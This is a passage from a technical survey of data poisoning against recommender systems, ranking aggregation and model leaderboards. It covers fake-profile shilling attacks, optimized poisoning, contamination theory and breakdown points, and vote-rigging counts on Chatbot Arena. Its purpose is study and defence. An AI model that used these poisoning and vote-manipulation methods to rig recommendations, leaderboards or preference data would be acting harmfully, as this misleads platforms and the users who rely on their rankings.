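Researchers have studied such disguises since the early 2000s under the name "shilling attacks". A fake profile contains the item the injector wants to promote, plus filler items that make the account look like a real person's. The early work used star ratings and recommenders that predict a user's rating from those of the most similar users. In an example from Mobasher and colleagues, the real user most similar to Alice gave a book 2 out of 5, so the system predicts that Alice would give it a 2. An injected profile that matches Alice's ratings more closely gives the book a 5, which changes the prediction to 5.

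The crudest profiles rate filler items at random around the overall average. They require almost no knowledge, and Mobasher and colleagues found them not very effective, which is unsurprising because a random profile doesn't resemble any particular user. Using each item's own average works better but requires the injector to know those averages. The "bandwagon" pattern avoids this requirement by using popular items as filler. Bestsellers appear in many real histories, so a profile full of them overlaps with many real users, and anyone can look up a bestseller list.

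Both improvements did poorly against recommenders that compare items instead of users. These predict Alice's rating of a book from her own ratings of books with a similar pattern of scores. An injector controls every rating in a fake user's profile, but can only add to an item's ratings, and the genuine ones remain. Mobasher and colleagues overcame this limit with filler that one group of users already likes, which makes the promoted item look similar to that group's favourites. In the vector formula above, popular filler gives a fake account a modest dot product with many users, while filler from one genre gives it a large dot product with a few.

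These results only partly apply to click logs. Burke and colleagues observe that an attacker needs a program that visits the site and behaves like a reader, rather than one that simply assigns ratings to a list of web pages. Click logs also have no direct equivalent of the one-star ratings that made some fake profiles more effective.

Fixed patterns have a weakness that Wang, Yu and colleagues stress: once defenders have worked out the pattern, they can filter for it. Researchers have since moved to profiles that an optimization procedure chooses for a particular system. Let $D$ be the genuine log and $F$ the fake entries. The injector's problem has two levels:

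$$\max_{F}\;A\bigl(\theta^*(F)\bigr)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(F)=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta;\,D\cup F).$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, in which the learner finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that best fit the combined log. In the left-hand part, the injector chooses the data $F$ in anticipation of that training. $A$ measures the injector's success, for example as the share of real users who see the promoted item among their top ten. The injector can create at most $m$ accounts with at most $s$ events each, so the corruption budget is $K=ms$. With random noise, nobody chooses $F$, so only the training problem exists.

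If $x$ is one entry in the fake data, the chain rule gives its value to the injector:

$$\frac{dA}{dx}=\nabla_\theta A(\theta^*)\cdot\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}.$$

The last factor is the entry's influence, meaning how far it moves the learned parameters. The dot product keeps only the movement that helps the injector. A random error may move the parameters far in a direction that doesn't affect $A$, whereas the injector looks for entries where both factors point in the same direction.

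Finding an exact solution is computationally infeasible. Ten accounts with 20 events each and a catalogue of 1,000 items allow on the order of $10^{600}$ combinations, according to *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore let the entries take fractional values, alternate between training the model and improving the fakes, and convert the result back into ordinary ratings or clicks. Fang and colleagues found that their approximately optimized profiles beat earlier kinds on a recommender that ranks items by random walks through a network of users and items, with the largest relative gains for unpopular items. They also trained a detector on examples of genuine and fake users. It missed between 20% and 50% of the fakes, and the attacks still worked after the platform removed the ones it caught.

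### What an injector has to know

Solving the two-level problem seems to require the platform's data and its model, and a real injector rarely has full access to either. The injector can collect some of the data from public profiles and open interfaces. They can also train a substitute model and hope that fakes designed for it work on the real system.

Fake profiles tuned on one recommender model also work on others, though less well. Xie and colleagues tested an existing method that tunes the profiles on a stand-in for the real system, in this case a matrix-factorisation model, using a film dataset and five randomly chosen target items. The fakes raised the rate at which the target items reached users' top ten by 32% on the stand-in and by 16%, 18% and 22% on three other recommenders. Xie and colleagues then propose tuning the fakes against the least favourable model in the neighbourhood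 of the stand-in. They report that this reduces the loss of effect on other models, which makes keeping the model secret a weaker defence than the first figures suggest.

An injector can also learn by experiment. Burke and colleagues describe probing attacks, in which someone makes a series of small changes, watches how the recommendations respond, and uses the results to plan a larger attack. Each probe takes time and accounts, so a platform can make probing not worth the effort without making it impossible. Mobasher and colleagues separate the effort of acquiring knowledge from the effort of carrying out an attack, and suggest that sites limit how fast an account can build up a profile. Such limits favour injectors who need only a few short profiles.

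Attacks can work even when the attacker has limited knowledge or resources. O'Mahony (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the system's data. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe a later method, SUI-Attack, which remains effective with only one fake user by carefully choosing the items that user interacts with.

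## Contamination models and the errors they make unavoidable

An adversary who corrupts the log can do some damage that no learning method can undo, even with unlimited data and computing power. Theorists quantify this damage by fixing what the adversary may do and looking for the smallest error that any learner could guarantee. That error depends mostly on whether the adversary can only add entries to the log or can also choose honest entries to overwrite.

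### Three adversaries

The weakest adversary works blind. In a model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in the 1960s, each log entry comes from the honest distribution $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from some other distribution $Q$ with probability $\varepsilon$, the contamination rate. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, write the result as the mixture

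$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q.$$

The adversary can choose any $Q$, but fixes it in advance and does not react to the data. A click farm that delivers a fixed order, say 5,000 clicks spread over a week, comes close to this.

In the malicious noise model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, the adversary knows every earlier example and can react to them, but doesn't know later ones. Each arriving example independently has probability $\varepsilon$ of going to the adversary, who can replace both the item and the label. An operator who watches a site's public rankings and adjusts a set of bots from hour to hour has roughly this power, and supplies part of the traffic but can't alter anyone else's.

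In the strongest of the three models, called nasty noise or strong contamination, the adversary sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it so that the number of replaced examples follows the same distribution as under malicious noise. Few outsiders have this much power. The model fits an employee with write access to the log or a labelling contractor who returns doctored comparisons and, more loosely, someone who takes over real accounts and withdraws their votes.

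Blanc and colleagues describe nasty noise as removing honest examples and then adding fake ones, whereas a malicious adversary can, roughly speaking, only add. When clicks are rare, an adversary who can alter honest examples can lower the click rate much more than one who can only add fake ones. Suppose an item has a true click rate of 10%, and the adversary controls 50 of its 1,000 impressions. If the adversary can only add, the 950 honest impressions produce 95 clicks and the fake ones produce between 0 and 50 more, so the recorded rate lies between 9.5% and 14.5%. If the adversary can alter any 50 of 1,000 honest impressions, it can erase 50 of the 100 real clicks or create 50 false ones, so the rate lies between 5% and 15%.

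### Two click rates, one log

Even Huber's blind adversary can make some questions impossible for any learner to answer. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) shows that if the total variation distance between two honest distributions is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, no learner can tell them apart under arbitrary contamination at rate $\varepsilon$. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For two click rates, it is the gap between them, so 10% and 15% are 0.05 apart.

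One can prove this by constructing the fake data, using a method from Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. Let the honest distributions be $P_0$ and $P_1$, at distance $t$. For each possible outcome $x$, take the larger of the two probabilities. These maxima add up to $1+t$, so dividing by $1+t$ gives a proper distribution:

$$M(x)=\frac{\max\bigl(P_0(x),P_1(x)\bigr)}{1+t}.$$

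The adversary's aim is to make the log look like $M$ in both cases. If the truth is $P_0$, the fake entries have to fill the gap between $M$ and the honest data:

$$Q_0(x)=\frac{M(x)-(1-\varepsilon)P_0(x)}{\varepsilon},$$

and $Q_1$ has the same form with $P_1$. Each adds up to 1. They are also never negative, because $t\le\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ means that $1+t\le 1/(1-\varepsilon)$, and so $M(x)$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the larger of $P_0(x)$ and $P_1(x)$. Both $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are therefore distributions that an adversary could use, and both mixtures equal $M$. A learner with infinitely many entries would know $M$ exactly and still have no idea which truth produced it.

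When an adversary controls $\varepsilon=5\%$ of impressions, two true click rates can produce the same recorded rate if they differ by at most $0.05/0.95$, or 5.3 percentage points. Rates of 10% and 15% are close enough. If the true rate is 10%, the adversary records clicks on 95.7% of the impressions it controls. If the true rate is 15%, it records clicks on 0.7% of them. The recorded rate is 14.3% in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from the log whether the adversary is promoting a mediocre item or holding back a good one.

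A recorded rate $r$ is consistent with any true rate from $(r-\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$ to $r/(1-\varepsilon)$. When $\varepsilon$ is 5%, a recorded rate of 14.3% is consistent with true rates from 9.8% to 15.0%. The midpoint is the safest estimate, but it may be off by 2.6 points. Chance error falls below 2.6 points after about 180 impressions, so collecting more data after that mainly reduces chance error, which is already the smaller of the two.

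Rates just beyond the limit can be distinguished, but only with a lot of data. With 5% contamination, a true rate of 10% gives an observed rate of at most 14.5%, and a true rate of 16% gives one of at least 15.2%. A cutoff halfway between those two bounds would separate them, but measuring the observed rate precisely enough takes more than 90,000 impressions. The engineer would also have to know $\varepsilon$ to place the cutoff. Chen and colleagues note that nobody can estimate $\varepsilon$ when $Q$ is unspecified. Fake entries that copy honest behaviour exactly, for instance, are undetectable. With random flips, the engineer can at least get an upper bound on the flip rate from the data.

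Chen and colleagues analyse a test that works without knowing $\varepsilon$. It finds the event whose probability differs most between the two candidate distributions, then picks the candidate whose prediction is closer to the observed frequency. The guarantee holds when the two predictions differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, which is 10 percentage points here. For click rates of 10% and 25%, about 4,800 impressions keep the risk of a wrong choice below 1%.

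The $\varepsilon$ in these formulas is the share of fakes among the item's impressions, which can be far higher than the share in the whole log. If a site has 1,000 equally popular items and 0.1% of its log is fake, an injector who puts all the fakes on one item supplies half of that item's impressions. At $\varepsilon=1/2$ the limit reaches 1, and any click rate can be made to look like any other. Qiao and Valiant mention that even then the learner can get something useful by returning a short list of candidate answers or by consulting a small set of verified data.

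### The malicious noise that a learner can tolerate

A similar limit applies to learned rules. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below $\alpha$ unless the malicious noise rate satisfies

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

For a target error of 5% the rate must stay below 4.8%, and for 1% it must stay below 0.99%.

Diochnos proves the theorem with two kinds of example and two candidate rules. Suppose 95% of a site's impressions are of mainstream films, which both rules predict the audience likes. The other 5% are of documentaries, which the audience likes under one rule and dislikes under the other. Among 1,000 honest impressions, 50 are of documentaries and have correct labels. The adversary adds 50 documentary impressions with the opposite label, so the learner sees 50 with each label. The log would look the same if the other rule were true. Whichever rule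 the learner picks could therefore be wrong about every documentary, an error of 5%. The fake examples make up 50 of 1,050, which is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. An adversary who controls a larger share can use the surplus to submit honest examples, so higher rates are no easier for the learner.

The theorem covers nearly any set of rules worth learning, since it requires only that the set contain two rules that agree on one example and disagree on another. But the proof uses the least favourable mix of films. If data on other films helped to settle the question about documentaries, the adversary might have to fake more of the data.

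Random flips, by contrast, are tolerable at any rate below one half, because most of the documentary labels would still be right.

### The power to choose the target

The malicious adversary in this example chose the labels and also chose to attach them to documentaries. It would lose most of its power if it couldn't choose where the labels went. Sloan's result, covered in the discussion of random noise, shows that an adversary who can only decide whether to flip randomly selected labels does no more harm than random flips to a learner that minimizes disagreements. At a rate of 40%, the adversary gets to decide on about 20 of the 50 documentary labels. The worst it can do is flip all 20, which random noise does anyway. Diochnos finds it somewhat paradoxical to call this noise malicious, because it generally produces fewer wrong labels than random noise does.

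Sloan's result assumes that one candidate rule is perfect, which is unrealistic for recommenders, and the result can fail without that assumption. Suppose two models are wrong on 10% and 20% of examples, with no mistakes in common, and the coin gives the adversary control of 30% of labels. If the adversary flips all of those labels, the effect is the same as random noise, and the learner still picks the better model. But the adversary can instead flip only the labels it controls on examples that the better model gets right and the worse one gets wrong. The better model then disagrees with 16% of the labels and the worse one with 14%, so the learner picks the worse model.

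An adversary who can choose which labels to flip needs far fewer flips than random corruption would. Flipping 26 of the 50 documentary labels, or 2.6% of the log, is enough to create a false majority and mislead the site about documentaries. Adding 51 fake impressions has the same effect. If the flips were random, the adversary would need to flip about half of the entire log. Diochnos gives a larger example with many groups of inputs and rules that assign one label to each group. There, a corruption budget slightly above $\alpha/2$ forces an error of at least $\alpha$.

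### Adding fakes and altering honest entries

With unlimited computing power, the error under nasty noise is only about twice the error under malicious noise. Picking the rule that has the fewest disagreements with the data gives an error of about $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ under malicious noise and $2\varepsilon$ under nasty noise, and Blanc and colleagues cite proofs that no learner with fixed predictions can do better. At $\varepsilon=5\%$, these errors are 5.3% and 10%.

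Blanc and colleagues found that, for efficient algorithms, the gap between malicious and nasty noise depends on whether the learner has to work for every input distribution. If it does, one can convert any efficient learner with error $\tau$ under malicious noise into one with error of about $\tau(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon$ under nasty noise. This is possible because removing honest examples has the same effect as changing the input distribution, and the learner already works for any distribution.

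If the learner only has to work for one known distribution of examples, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily wide. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues constructed rules that an efficient algorithm can learn with malicious noise at a given rate. With nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate, or any smaller fraction chosen in advance, no efficient algorithm reaches 51% accuracy. The labels encode a secret key. A nasty adversary can alter an entry without leaving a contradiction, whereas a malicious adversary can only add entries, so it has to place a false copy of an example beside the true one. The learner can then tell from the contradiction that this part of the key is unreliable.

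These rules are artificial, as Blanc and colleagues acknowledge, and a gap this wide may never arise in a recommender. Their more practical result covers algorithms whose output doesn't change when someone adds the same example twice with opposite labels. For these algorithms, malicious and nasty noise are equivalent up to a factor of two in the rate. An adversary who can only add examples needs two fakes instead of one to alter an entry, because the first cancels the honest example and the second replaces it.

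### Randomized predictions

A learner can halve the error that malicious noise makes unavoidable by randomizing its predictions. In the documentary example, any fixed prediction may be wrong for all the documentaries, which are 5% of honest impressions. A predictor that tosses a coin for each documentary is wrong on 2.5% of impressions, whichever rule is true. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that this works in general, with an error arbitrarily close to

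$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had shown in 1999 that no learner could do better, but with a reasonable amount of data their method only cut the error to six sevenths of the error of the best fixed prediction. Blanc's algorithm looks for one randomized predictor that does well on every subset of the data that some candidate rule fits perfectly, since any of those subsets might be the uncorrupted one. The guarantee covers all noise rates at once, so the algorithm does not need to know $\varepsilon$.

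The table applies Blanc's formulas to a contamination rate of 5%.

| What the adversary can do | Best error, fixed predictions | Best error, randomized predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Replace randomly assigned examples | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Replace examples of their choice | 10% | 7.5% |
| The same, but the learner knows the true mix of inputs | 10% | 5% |
| Change only labels, of their choice | 10% | 5% |

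In the third row, a clean sample of inputs without labels is enough. A platform might have something close to that from accounts it has verified. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) describes a method that combines a reference sample with ordinary error minimization. Halving the permitted excess error requires a contaminated sample about four times as large and a reference sample about sixteen times as large.

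Tossing a coin lowers the worst-case error but doesn't identify the true rule, so half of the documentary impressions still get the wrong prediction. The coin is needed mainly when a single input accounts for a large share of the data. Blanc shows that without such inputs, tossing the coin once for each input and keeping the result turns the randomized predictor into a fixed one with similar error. A popular item may recur constantly in a click log, but most user-item pairs are rare.

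### Contamination by user

The limits so far treat every event separately, but a platform also knows which account produced each one. Qiao and Valiant consider a phone keyboard that learns corrections from millions of people, each of whom types too little to learn from alone. They think some groups would probably try to manipulate it. In their model, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of users is fake, every user supplies $k$ labels, and the fake users choose theirs after seeing all the honest ones. Grouping the labels by user lowers the unavoidable error from order $\varepsilon$ to order $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$.

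Grouping labels by user helps because extreme users stand out. Suppose each user sees 100 items and honest users click 10 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If 5% of users are fake and click everything, they raise the overall click rate by 4.5 percentage points, but a user with 100 clicks is easy to spot. To blend in, the fake users might stop at 16 clicks, two standard deviations above the honest average, which would raise the overall rate by only 0.3 points.

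The indistinguishability proof also works for a user's whole set of $k$ labels instead of a single event. When two click rates differ by a small amount $d$, the corresponding sets of labels are about $d\sqrt{k}$ apart, up to a constant. The adversary can hide distances up to about $\varepsilon$, so it can hide click-rate differences only up to about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$. Qiao and Valiant show that near a click rate of 50%, a difference of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2k}$ stays hidden even with infinitely many users. With 5% fake users and 50 labels per user, that difference is half a percentage point.

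Qiao and Valiant also give an algorithm that matches the limit up to a large constant factor. Their proof requires fewer than one fake user in 900 and bounds the error in a single click rate by $60\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$. Contamination can shift a plain average by at most $\varepsilon$, so the guarantee is an improvement only if each user supplies more than 3,600 labels, although the method may do better in practice. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Researchers have since looked for faster methods, and *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) aims for an error of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)/k}$, which at $\varepsilon=5\%$ is about 1.7 times $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$.

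Most users supply few labels, which limits the gain from grouping labels by user. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) uses film ratings as its standard example of this problem. If each user sees a video once, each supplies only one label for it ($k = 1$), and grouping doesn't help. Grouping does help when many of a user's labels carry information about the same quantity, such as how much a high position on the page increases clicks.

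Honest users also differ from one another, which makes fake users harder to detect. If some honest people click 30% of what they see, fake users can make 30 clicks per 100 items without standing out, which raises the overall rate by 1 percentage point instead of 0.3. Qiao and Valiant allow for such differences, but the differences add an error that does not shrink as $k$ grows.

Even so, counting by user can greatly reduce the contamination rate. On a service with 100,000 honest listeners who each play 20 songs a day, the 661,440 daily streams that Michael Smith planned would be 25% of the plays, but his 1,040 accounts would be only 1% of the users. Learning from the same number of plays per account would therefore cut $\varepsilon$ from 25% to 1%. Smith would have needed about 33,000 accounts to get back to 25%.

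## Breakdown points of averages, rankings and preference models

Contamination limits how accurate any learner can be, and many common learners do much worse than that limit. Statisticians compare estimators by their breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968. In 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a simple version for finite samples, defined as the smallest number of entries an adversary has to replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far, divided by the sample size.

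### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Ten people watch a video for 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10 minutes. The mean is 5 minutes and the median is 4.5. A 20% trimmed mean drops the two shortest and two longest times and averages the other six, which gives 4.7. The table shows what happens if an injector replaces the longest times with fake sessions of 1,000 minutes.

| Fake sessions | Mean | 20% trimmed mean | Median |
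|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 104 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 302 | 170 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 501 | 502 | 502 |

A single fake session can move the mean by any amount if it is long enough, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$, which is practically zero in a large sample. The trimmed mean breaks once there are more fakes than it drops from one end, so its breakdown point is about 20%. The median breaks only when half the entries are fake, and no reasonable average has a higher breakdown point.

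An estimate can be quite wrong before it breaks down. If four fake times replace the four shortest times instead, the median rises from 4.5 to 9.5 minutes.

### How many fake clicks reverse a decision

These remedies don't transfer directly to clicks. A fake click is a 1, just like a real one, so no label can be an extreme outlier. If a share $\varepsilon$ of an item's labels is fake, its click rate moves by at most $\varepsilon$, so the mean never breaks down by the textbook definition. The median is nearly useless because it is 0 for every item with a click rate below one half, whether that rate is 1% or 40%. A 20% trimmed mean drops every click, real or fake, on an item whose rate is below 20%.

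A more useful question is how many fake labels reverse a decision. Suppose item A has $n$ impressions and a click rate of $p$, and its rival B has a higher rate, $q$. An injector adds $k$ fake impressions of A, all of them clicked. A overtakes B when

$$\frac{np+k}{n+k}>q,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad k>\frac{n(q-p)}{1-q}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$, $p=10\%$ and $q=12\%$, the right-hand side is 227.3, so 228 fake clicks are enough. In an earlier example, the same formula gives the 22 clicks that put an eleventh-placed item into the top ten.

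If B also has 10,000 impressions, the gap of two percentage points in the honest data is about 4.5 standard errors, which by ordinary standards leaves little doubt about which item is better. But a standard error measures only the risk from chance. The fakes needed to reverse the order make up a share $(q-p)/(1-p)$ of A's impressions, or 2.2%, however large the sample is. This share is the breakdown point of the decision. The number of fakes needed is proportional to $n$, so it takes few fakes to promote an item with little data.

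Lowering B's click rate is harder than raising A's. To bring B's rate below A's, an adversary must add more than $n(q-p)/p$ fake impressions of B without a click, which is 2,000 here. Most honest impressions have no click either, so one more barely changes the rate. An adversary who can overwrite A's labels needs to change only 201.

Grouping the labels first makes the median somewhat useful again. If A collected its 10,000 impressions evenly over 100 days, the site could take the median of its daily click rates. An injector who added all 228 fakes in one afternoon would distort only one day's rate. But an injector who knew about the median could add three clicks a day, which would lift a typical day from 10 clicks in 100 impressions to 13 in 103, or 12.6%. That takes 300 fake clicks, only about a third more than the 228 in the first case.

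### Consensus rankings

Voting theorists define the margin of victory as the smallest number of changed votes that would produce a different winner. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) distinguishes this margin from the damage to the ranking as a whole. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, measure that wider damage with a breakdown function. For each $\delta$, the function gives the smallest share of votes that an adversary must change to reverse at least a fraction $\delta$ of the item pairs in the consensus. A single breakdown point would not be enough, because the error in a ranking has a maximum, which it reaches when the order is fully reversed.

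Goibert and colleagues mainly study the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the voters' own rankings on the fewest pairs of items, on average. In one of their examples with four items, changing less than 5% of the votes reversed the order of more than half of the pairs. An adversary has to change a large share of the votes to alter the consensus when nearly all voters submit the same ranking, but a slight change can completely reverse it when their rankings are close to random.

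Strong overall agreement among voters doesn't protect the order of two nearly tied items. If 51 of 100 voters put A above B, an adversary can reverse their order by changing two votes, even if everyone agrees about every other pair. Goibert and colleagues think fake reviews work this way in practice, lifting a product above its nearest alternatives with little effort.

Their remedy is to allow ties by merging neighbouring items into one group when voters' preferences between them are close enough to even. In tests with four items, this made the ranking much harder to break and reduced accuracy very little. It seems less helpful for a recommender, which still has to put one of the tied items first. A site could choose the order at random, but the injector would get half of the top placements instead of all of them.

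### Corrupted comparisons

Bradley–Terry scores are estimated from comparisons between pairs, and an adversary can exploit which pairs the log covers. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) examines when the true scores can still be recovered if an adversary can add, delete or falsify the recorded win rates of whole pairs. It assumes enough comparisons per pair to eliminate random error in the win rates.

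The most dangerous attack splits the items into two groups and adds the same constant to every score in one group. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on score differences, so all comparisons within each group still fit, and the adversary needs to falsify only pairs that cross between the groups. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the true scores are recoverable exactly when honest pairs outnumber corrupted ones across every split.

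A ranking built from pairwise comparisons is vulnerable where few comparisons link two groups of items. If a log has thousands of comparisons among comedies and thousands among documentaries, but only nine between the two, falsifying five of those nine can move every documentary above every comedy. Agarwal and colleagues found public datasets in which one corrupted pair was enough to make the true scores unrecoverable.

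When the log contains randomly chosen pairs, the limit on corruption is a quarter of each item's pairs. If one splits the items into equal halves, about half of each item's pairs cross the split. Corrupting half of those, a quarter of the total, leaves as many corrupted crossing pairs as uncorrupted ones.

Efficient algorithms have guarantees only for corruption levels far below that limit. Agarwal and colleagues' own method checks loops of comparisons for contradictions. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, a recorded lead of 3 for C over A means that at least one of the three is wrong. They proved that the method works when the adversary corrupts less than 0.8% of each item's pairs, although it tolerated much more in their experiments. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) applies a related idea to preference data for language models. For Bradley–Terry data, its guarantee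 covers corruption of less than 0.1% of each answer's comparisons.

The limit rises to one half when hostile voters can't choose which pairs they judge. In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) assign pairs to voters at random, so hostile voters can't concentrate their votes on a few crucial comparisons. If hostile voters are a fixed share of the total, they can still keep the error of Rank Centrality, a standard method, from vanishing as the data grow by always voting for the worse item. Datar and colleagues' algorithm recovers the scores as long as honest voters are in the majority and each pair gets enough votes. They also prove that no algorithm can do so reliably once half the voters are hostile. Most recommenders have less protection, because users largely choose what to click.

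### A few votes at the top of a leaderboard

Researchers have counted how many votes it would take to change real Bradley–Terry rankings. Most of this work uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and publishes the ranking.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes one could delete to change the leader. Trying every subset would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models. With only two models, $n$ votes and a predicted probability $p$ that the stronger one wins, deleting a vote changes the gap by about

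$$\frac{p-y}{n\,p(1-p)},$$

where $y$ is 1 if the stronger model won and 0 if it lost. As with unexpected clicks, surprising results count most, so deleting an upset moves the gap much further than deleting an expected win. In a full leaderboard, a matrix replaces the denominator and spreads the effect to the other models. Huang and colleagues deleted the most influential votes and then refitted the scores exactly, to check that the order really changed.

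Deleting two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the leader on Chatbot Arena from one version of GPT-4 to another. Both votes were upsets, in which the second-placed model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. On MT-bench, where expert annotators compare answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the leader required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that the better questions and annotators explain the difference. But MT-bench also has only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make the leader harder to change.

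An outsider usually can't delete other people's votes, so *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also covers added and reversed votes. The table shows how many vote changes the search needed to replace the leader, with a limit of 5% of the data.

| Dataset | Votes | Deleted | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
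| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | Over 5% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 | Over 5% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | Over 5% |

These searches are approximate, so a smaller set of votes may be enough. For WebDev Arena, Huang and colleagues needed 18 deletions, while Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179. The contrast with random error is more reliable. As many as 30 randomly chosen changes barely affected the overall ranking. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking and separating their confidence intervals took about 13 times as many targeted changes as just reversing their scores.

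Other simulations needed many more votes. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. The 696 votes required about 45,000 visits, because the model being promoted seldom came up. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) improved models' ranks by adding hundreds of votes to about 1.7 million. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 2,000 votes in a dataset of 100,000 could lift many models by two or three places.

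Much of the spread in these counts comes from differences in the size of the lead and the amount of data. If a model wins a share $\tfrac12+\delta$ of $n$ head-to-head votes, reversing its lead takes more than $2\delta n$ added votes, or more than $\delta n$ flipped ones. On Chatbot Arena's published scale, a 5-point lead means winning 50.7% of the time. With 10,000 head-to-head votes, about 144 added false votes would cancel that lead. Cancelling a 70-point lead, or a 60% win rate, would take about 2,000.

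A leaderboard could publish such a number beside each claim. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, do this by imagining a gambler who bets on one model at every vote. The gambler starts with 1 unit and multiplies it by $1+\lambda/2$ after a win and by $1-\lambda/2$ after a loss, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the model had no real advantage and all votes were honest, the gambler's wealth $W$ would ever reach 20 with a probability of at most 5%. A forged vote can multiply it by at most $1+\lambda/2$, so the lead withstands

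$$\frac{\ln(W/20)}{\ln(1+\lambda/2)}$$

forged votes, rounded down. For 6,000 wins in 10,000 votes and $\lambda=0.2$, that is 1,546, compared with the 2,000 that would exactly cancel the lead. The guarantee holds even if the injector watches the published number and submits all the fakes in one burst. It allows only about half as many altered votes.

On 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, Khosravi and Huo certified that clear leads would hold against about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes. For the closest of the four pairs they tracked, the figure was about 200. When they made claims about all pairs at once, they couldn't certify which of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher.

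### Many coordinates

In recommenders that learn vectors, error can also grow with the number of coordinates, which the breakdown point doesn't measure. In the simplified recommender described earlier, an item's vector starts as the average of its users' vectors. Replacing that average with the median of each coordinate would raise the breakdown point to one half, however many coordinates there are. But even with fewer than half of the users' vectors corrupted, the error would be larger when the vectors had more coordinates.

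Suppose each coordinate of the honest vectors follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of the others. An injector controls 5% of the vectors and places all of them above the centre in every coordinate. The median of the mixture then has to lie above $0.5/0.95$, or 52.6%, of the honest values, which puts it 0.066 standard deviations too high. That is a small error in one coordinate, but the same thing happens in all $d$ of them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total error is

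$$0.066\sqrt d,$$

or 0.53 for 64 coordinates and 2.1 for 1,024.

The fake vectors need not look unusual. With 64 coordinates, the injector can set every one to 1, a common value for an honest user. This gives the vector a length of 8, about that of a typical honest vector, so checking lengths won't expose it. Against these fakes, the plain average does slightly better than the median, moving by 0.05 in each coordinate, a distance of 0.40 overall. The median has no advantage here because it limits the effect of extreme values, and these fakes contain none.

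Real users' tastes are correlated, so the effective number of coordinates is probably smaller than the length of the vector. The fakes stand out along the diagonal on which all coordinates rise together. They lie eight standard deviations from the centre in that direction, and newer filtering methods search for such directions. According to Agarwal and colleagues, statisticians long had to choose between accurate estimators that took too long to compute and fast ones that were less accurate, until a method published in 2017 achieved both speed and accuracy for bell-curve data.

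## Denoising methods for clicks and views and what they assume

A false click looks the same in the log as a real one, so denoising methods, which clean click logs, judge each click by how well it fits what a model has learned from the others. Researchers have mostly designed these methods for honest mistakes, and each method makes its own assumption about what those mistakes look like.

### Dropping the clicks that fit worst

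The most common assumption is the small-loss rule, which treats examples the model fits easily as clean and examples it fits badly as noise. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, applied it to recommenders after observing how NeuMF, a neural recommender, learned from the Adressa news clicks. Early in training, clicks that led to less than ten seconds of reading had clearly higher losses than the rest. By the end, the two groups had similar losses because the model was large enough to memorise both. False clicks probably take longer to fit because an article a reader dislikes resembles the ones that reader ignored, which are labelled 0, so a click on it contradicts the pattern.

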